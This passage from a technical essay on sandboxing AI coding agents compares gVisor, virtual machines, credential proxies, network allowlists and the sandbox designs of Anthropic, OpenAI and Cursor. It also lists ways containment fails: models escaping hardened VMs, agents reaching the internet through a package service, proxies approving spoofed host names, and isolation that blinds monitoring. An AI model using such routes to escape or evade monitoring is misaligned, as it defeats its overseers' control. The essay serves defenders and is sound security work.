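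Other mechanisms make the Sentry hard to bypass. By default, seccomp stops each system call and hands it to the Sentry, but gVisor can use the processor's virtualization features instead. The Sentry is itself confined and, in the usual configuration, cannot open files or create network connections on the host. A companion process opens files for it and passes back descriptors, much as in Ostia. An attacker who took control of the Sentry would still need a second flaw, in the host kernel, to escape.

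Chromium's *Sandbox*, the design document for the browser's sandbox on Windows, lists "Emulation is not security" as one of its principles. This conflicts with gVisor's emulation less than it appears to, because Chromium's developers object to relying on emulation by itself, and gVisor's developers put kernel restrictions around theirs.

A reimplementation of Linux is too large for anyone to verify in the way Anderson wanted, although gVisor's developers wrote theirs in Go, which rules out many memory errors, and keep code without that protection in separately named files. Programs also cannot use kernel features that the Sentry lacks.

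### Virtual machines and other hosts

Even if a program gains full administrative rights in a virtual machine, it still has to get past the hypervisor. The program does not make system calls to the host, and only certain events pass control from the virtual machine to the hypervisor.

gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation but point to their cost, since each one reserves memory and starts a complete kernel. They also warn against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system secure. The code that imitates a disk or network card can be more complicated than a system call, and the program that supports the virtual machine on the host often runs without a sandbox. OpenAI's strongest models have found escapes from hardened virtual machines, so a capable agent may be able to get through this boundary as well.

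Running the agent on a different computer puts the user's files and background services out of reach, apart from whatever the user sends there. Anthropic does this on claude.ai, its chat service, where the code Claude runs executes on Anthropic's servers and each session's files are temporary. Anthropic then has to protect its own systems and isolate customers from one another, which is a more familiar security problem. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends isolated machines for code that agents generate, with separate environments for users or jobs that must not share data.

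A separate host does not stop an agent from getting out through services it can still access. OpenAI's agents were running in isolated virtual machines when they used a package service to reach the internet.

### Removing credentials and network access

A credential that never enters the sandbox needs no rule to protect it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this design in the web version of Claude Code, where the agent has to save its changes to GitHub but must not hold the user's GitHub password or key. Inside the sandbox, git uses a limited credential to identify itself to a proxy, a program that relays its traffic. The proxy verifies this credential and checks the request, for example to make sure the agent is changing only its assigned branch. It then attaches the real credential and sends the request to GitHub.

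This is also delegation, but for an account instead of a file. The agent can still make a bad change to its assigned branch, but it has no GitHub key to use elsewhere.

Network access is harder to remove because agents need it to install software and read documentation. Anthropic argues that limits on files and limits on the network depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted network access can send out any private key it can read, and an agent with unrestricted file access can change the system to give itself network access.

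Most products therefore allow a list of destinations. Claude Code's sandboxed commands can reach the network only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which asks the user about unfamiliar domains. OpenAI's Codex is stricter by default, with network access off in its standard sandbox unless the user turns it on. When OpenAI uses Codex itself, it allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for the rest.

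A proxy can repeat the wrapper's mistake of approving a name. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the built-in proxy approves connections based on the host name the program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so a connection may reach a different destination from the one the proxy approved. Organizations that need a stronger guarantee can use a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but that proxy can read everything the agent sends through it.

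### How coding agents adopted sandboxes

Users accepted about 93 percent of Claude Code's approval prompts, and Anthropic noticed signs of approval fatigue within weeks of the launch. It then added an operating-system sandbox for shell commands, which reduced the number of prompts by 84 percent.

That figure measures prompts, not prevented harm. It bears on containment indirectly, because a person who sees fewer prompts may read them more carefully, and the commands that no longer need approval run within limits that do not depend on anyone's attention. Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupted the agent more frequently. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for the agent to go off course, which becomes harder as its commands grow longer.

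Cursor had a similar reason for building a sandbox. It decided against extremely detailed allowlists and let commands run automatically without network access.

Anthropic chose a different mechanism for each of its three products:

| Product | Where the code runs | Mechanism | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | gVisor | The code does not need the user's files |
| Claude Code | The user's machine | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux | Developers need fast access to their own tools and can judge most commands |
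| Claude Cowork | The user's machine | Virtual machine | Office workers cannot be expected to judge shell commands |

Bubblewrap is a Linux tool that builds a sandbox from namespaces.

Cowork's design has become less strict since its first version. Originally, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant it an exception. But any failure while the machine was starting made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the part that calls the model outside and kept code execution inside, so that Claude could still help the user with such a failure. It also moved the local MCP servers outside, partly because some of them have to work with other software on the host. Anthropic thinks moving the agent had little effect, since the code it executes is still confined, but administrators now have to decide which local servers to trust.

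A sandbox protects only users who have it turned on. In May 2026, Plaskett found that the command-line version of Claude Code had no sandbox by default, while Cursor's editor on macOS had one. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default in July 2026, and on Windows, Claude Code ran commands unsandboxed unless the user installed it in a Linux environment. When Codex is set to ask for permission to go beyond its sandbox, it works inside the sandbox by default.

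### What remains

A program contained by kernel restrictions still interacts with the kernel that enforces them, so a single kernel flaw can be enough to let it escape. Anthropic reports that the standard components it used (hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor) held up, while its own network proxy failed. It therefore recommends tools that have survived years of attack over newly written ones. By Anderson's standard, surviving attacks is weak evidence of security, but developers have little better evidence for components too large to verify.

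Sandbox rules can be too broad. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only to the project but read almost the entire computer. An agent can therefore read private files elsewhere on the machine unless the user adds rules against it, which leaves network limits as the main protection against a leak. Claude Code also combines the lists of writable directories from every settings file that applies, so users and projects can add to the directories a company permits. An option that lets the Linux sandbox run inside Docker weakens the sandbox considerably.

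An agent in Cowork's virtual machine can still damage the folder the user shares with it, which holds files the user cares about. Users can limit the damage by making the folder read-only, or by allowing changes but not deletions. As in Janus, the software has to resolve links before it checks a path. Even if the boundary works correctly, trusted tools outside the virtual machine may later run what the agent writes to the folder.

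After Cowork users' files were uploaded through Anthropic's own service, the company began treating each domain on an allowlist as a grant of every function available there, rather than just a place Claude could connect to. A large site such as GitHub offers many such functions.

Stronger isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. Companies that run monitoring software on employees' computers found that it could not see inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. Catching a persistent agent early therefore requires monitoring inside the virtual machine or at the proxy.

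### What interposition is still good for

Interposition works well when missing some requests would not cause serious harm. Gentoo, a Linux distribution whose users compile most of their software themselves, preloads a library into each build. The build may run with full administrative rights, so a badly written build could install files directly into the live system. The library checks file operations against a list of permitted locations, logs any outside it and returns an error. Gentoo describes this as a quality-assurance measure. Preloading misses programs that contain their own copy of the C library, so the tool uses a tracer for those.

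Warner (2017), in *Reviving the Sandbox project*, told fellow Gentoo developers that the preloaded library was not designed as a "security boundary" and was trivial to defeat. Build scripts can even change its limits through an official interface. The library is meant to detect unexpected behavior, because developers cannot ask a project to stop doing something they do not know about. People who write build scripts have no reason to evade the check, so it still finds real mistakes even though evading it would be easy.

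An agent's operator can use an interposer in the same way, to catch a misdirected deletion or notice a build writing to an unexpected place. The interposer can also keep a useful but incomplete log of ordinary activity.

Compatibility is the third good use of interposition. Chromium's sandbox uses Windows to remove nearly all of a process's rights, which would break code that expects to open files normally. Interceptions in the process therefore forward certain calls to a trusted process called the broker, which checks them and performs the permitted ones. Chromium's developers write that this mechanism "does not provide security". They assume that the code in the sandbox is malicious and may bypass the interceptions, in which case Windows denies the call. The sandbox first evaluates the policy inside the contained process, but only to save time, and the broker evaluates it again.

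Ostia's library and Plash's modified C library serve the same purpose. Secpoline is more ambitious, using memory keys and the kernel to protect an interposer that does make security decisions.

### Questions for judging a sandbox

Product names say little about these differences, since "sandbox" can mean a preloaded library or a virtual machine. Four questions bring them out:

| Question | Preloaded library | Claude Code's shell sandbox | Cowork's virtual machine |
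|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the decision happen? | Inside the contained process | In the kernel for files, and in an outside proxy for the network | Partly in the hypervisor, partly inside the virtual machine |
| Can the contained process reach it? | Yes | No, but the agent can ask to run a command outside | It may reach the inner part if it gains full rights there |
| Does every child inherit it? | Only if the library loads again | Yes | Yes |
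| What happens if it fails to start? | The program runs unchecked | By default, a warning appears and commands run unsandboxed | Claude can reply, but its code has nowhere to run |

Anthropic says that two of the six main protections around Cowork's virtual machine would still work against an agent with full administrative rights inside it. The other four are inside the virtual machine, and Anthropic keeps them small because the outer two provide most of the protection.

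A restriction can fail to reach other threads in the same process, as well as child processes. Until the eighth version of Landlock's interface, a thread that restricted itself also restricted its future children, but not the other threads already running in its process. Salaün describes an option that now covers all of the process's threads, but the developer has to request it.

Failures at startup are easy to miss. Researchers reported three vulnerabilities in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026 that let a project's files take effect before the user had agreed to trust the project. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings as it started and ran a command they contained. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code ignore such files until the user agrees to trust the project.

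A sandbox may also never start. Salaün's sample code for Landlock prints a message and carries on if the kernel does not support Landlock. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the standard security policy stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs until an administrator adds an exception. Claude Code has a setting that makes it exit in such cases, which Anthropic intends for organizations that require the sandbox. An operator can test that setting by starting the agent on a machine where the sandbox cannot run.
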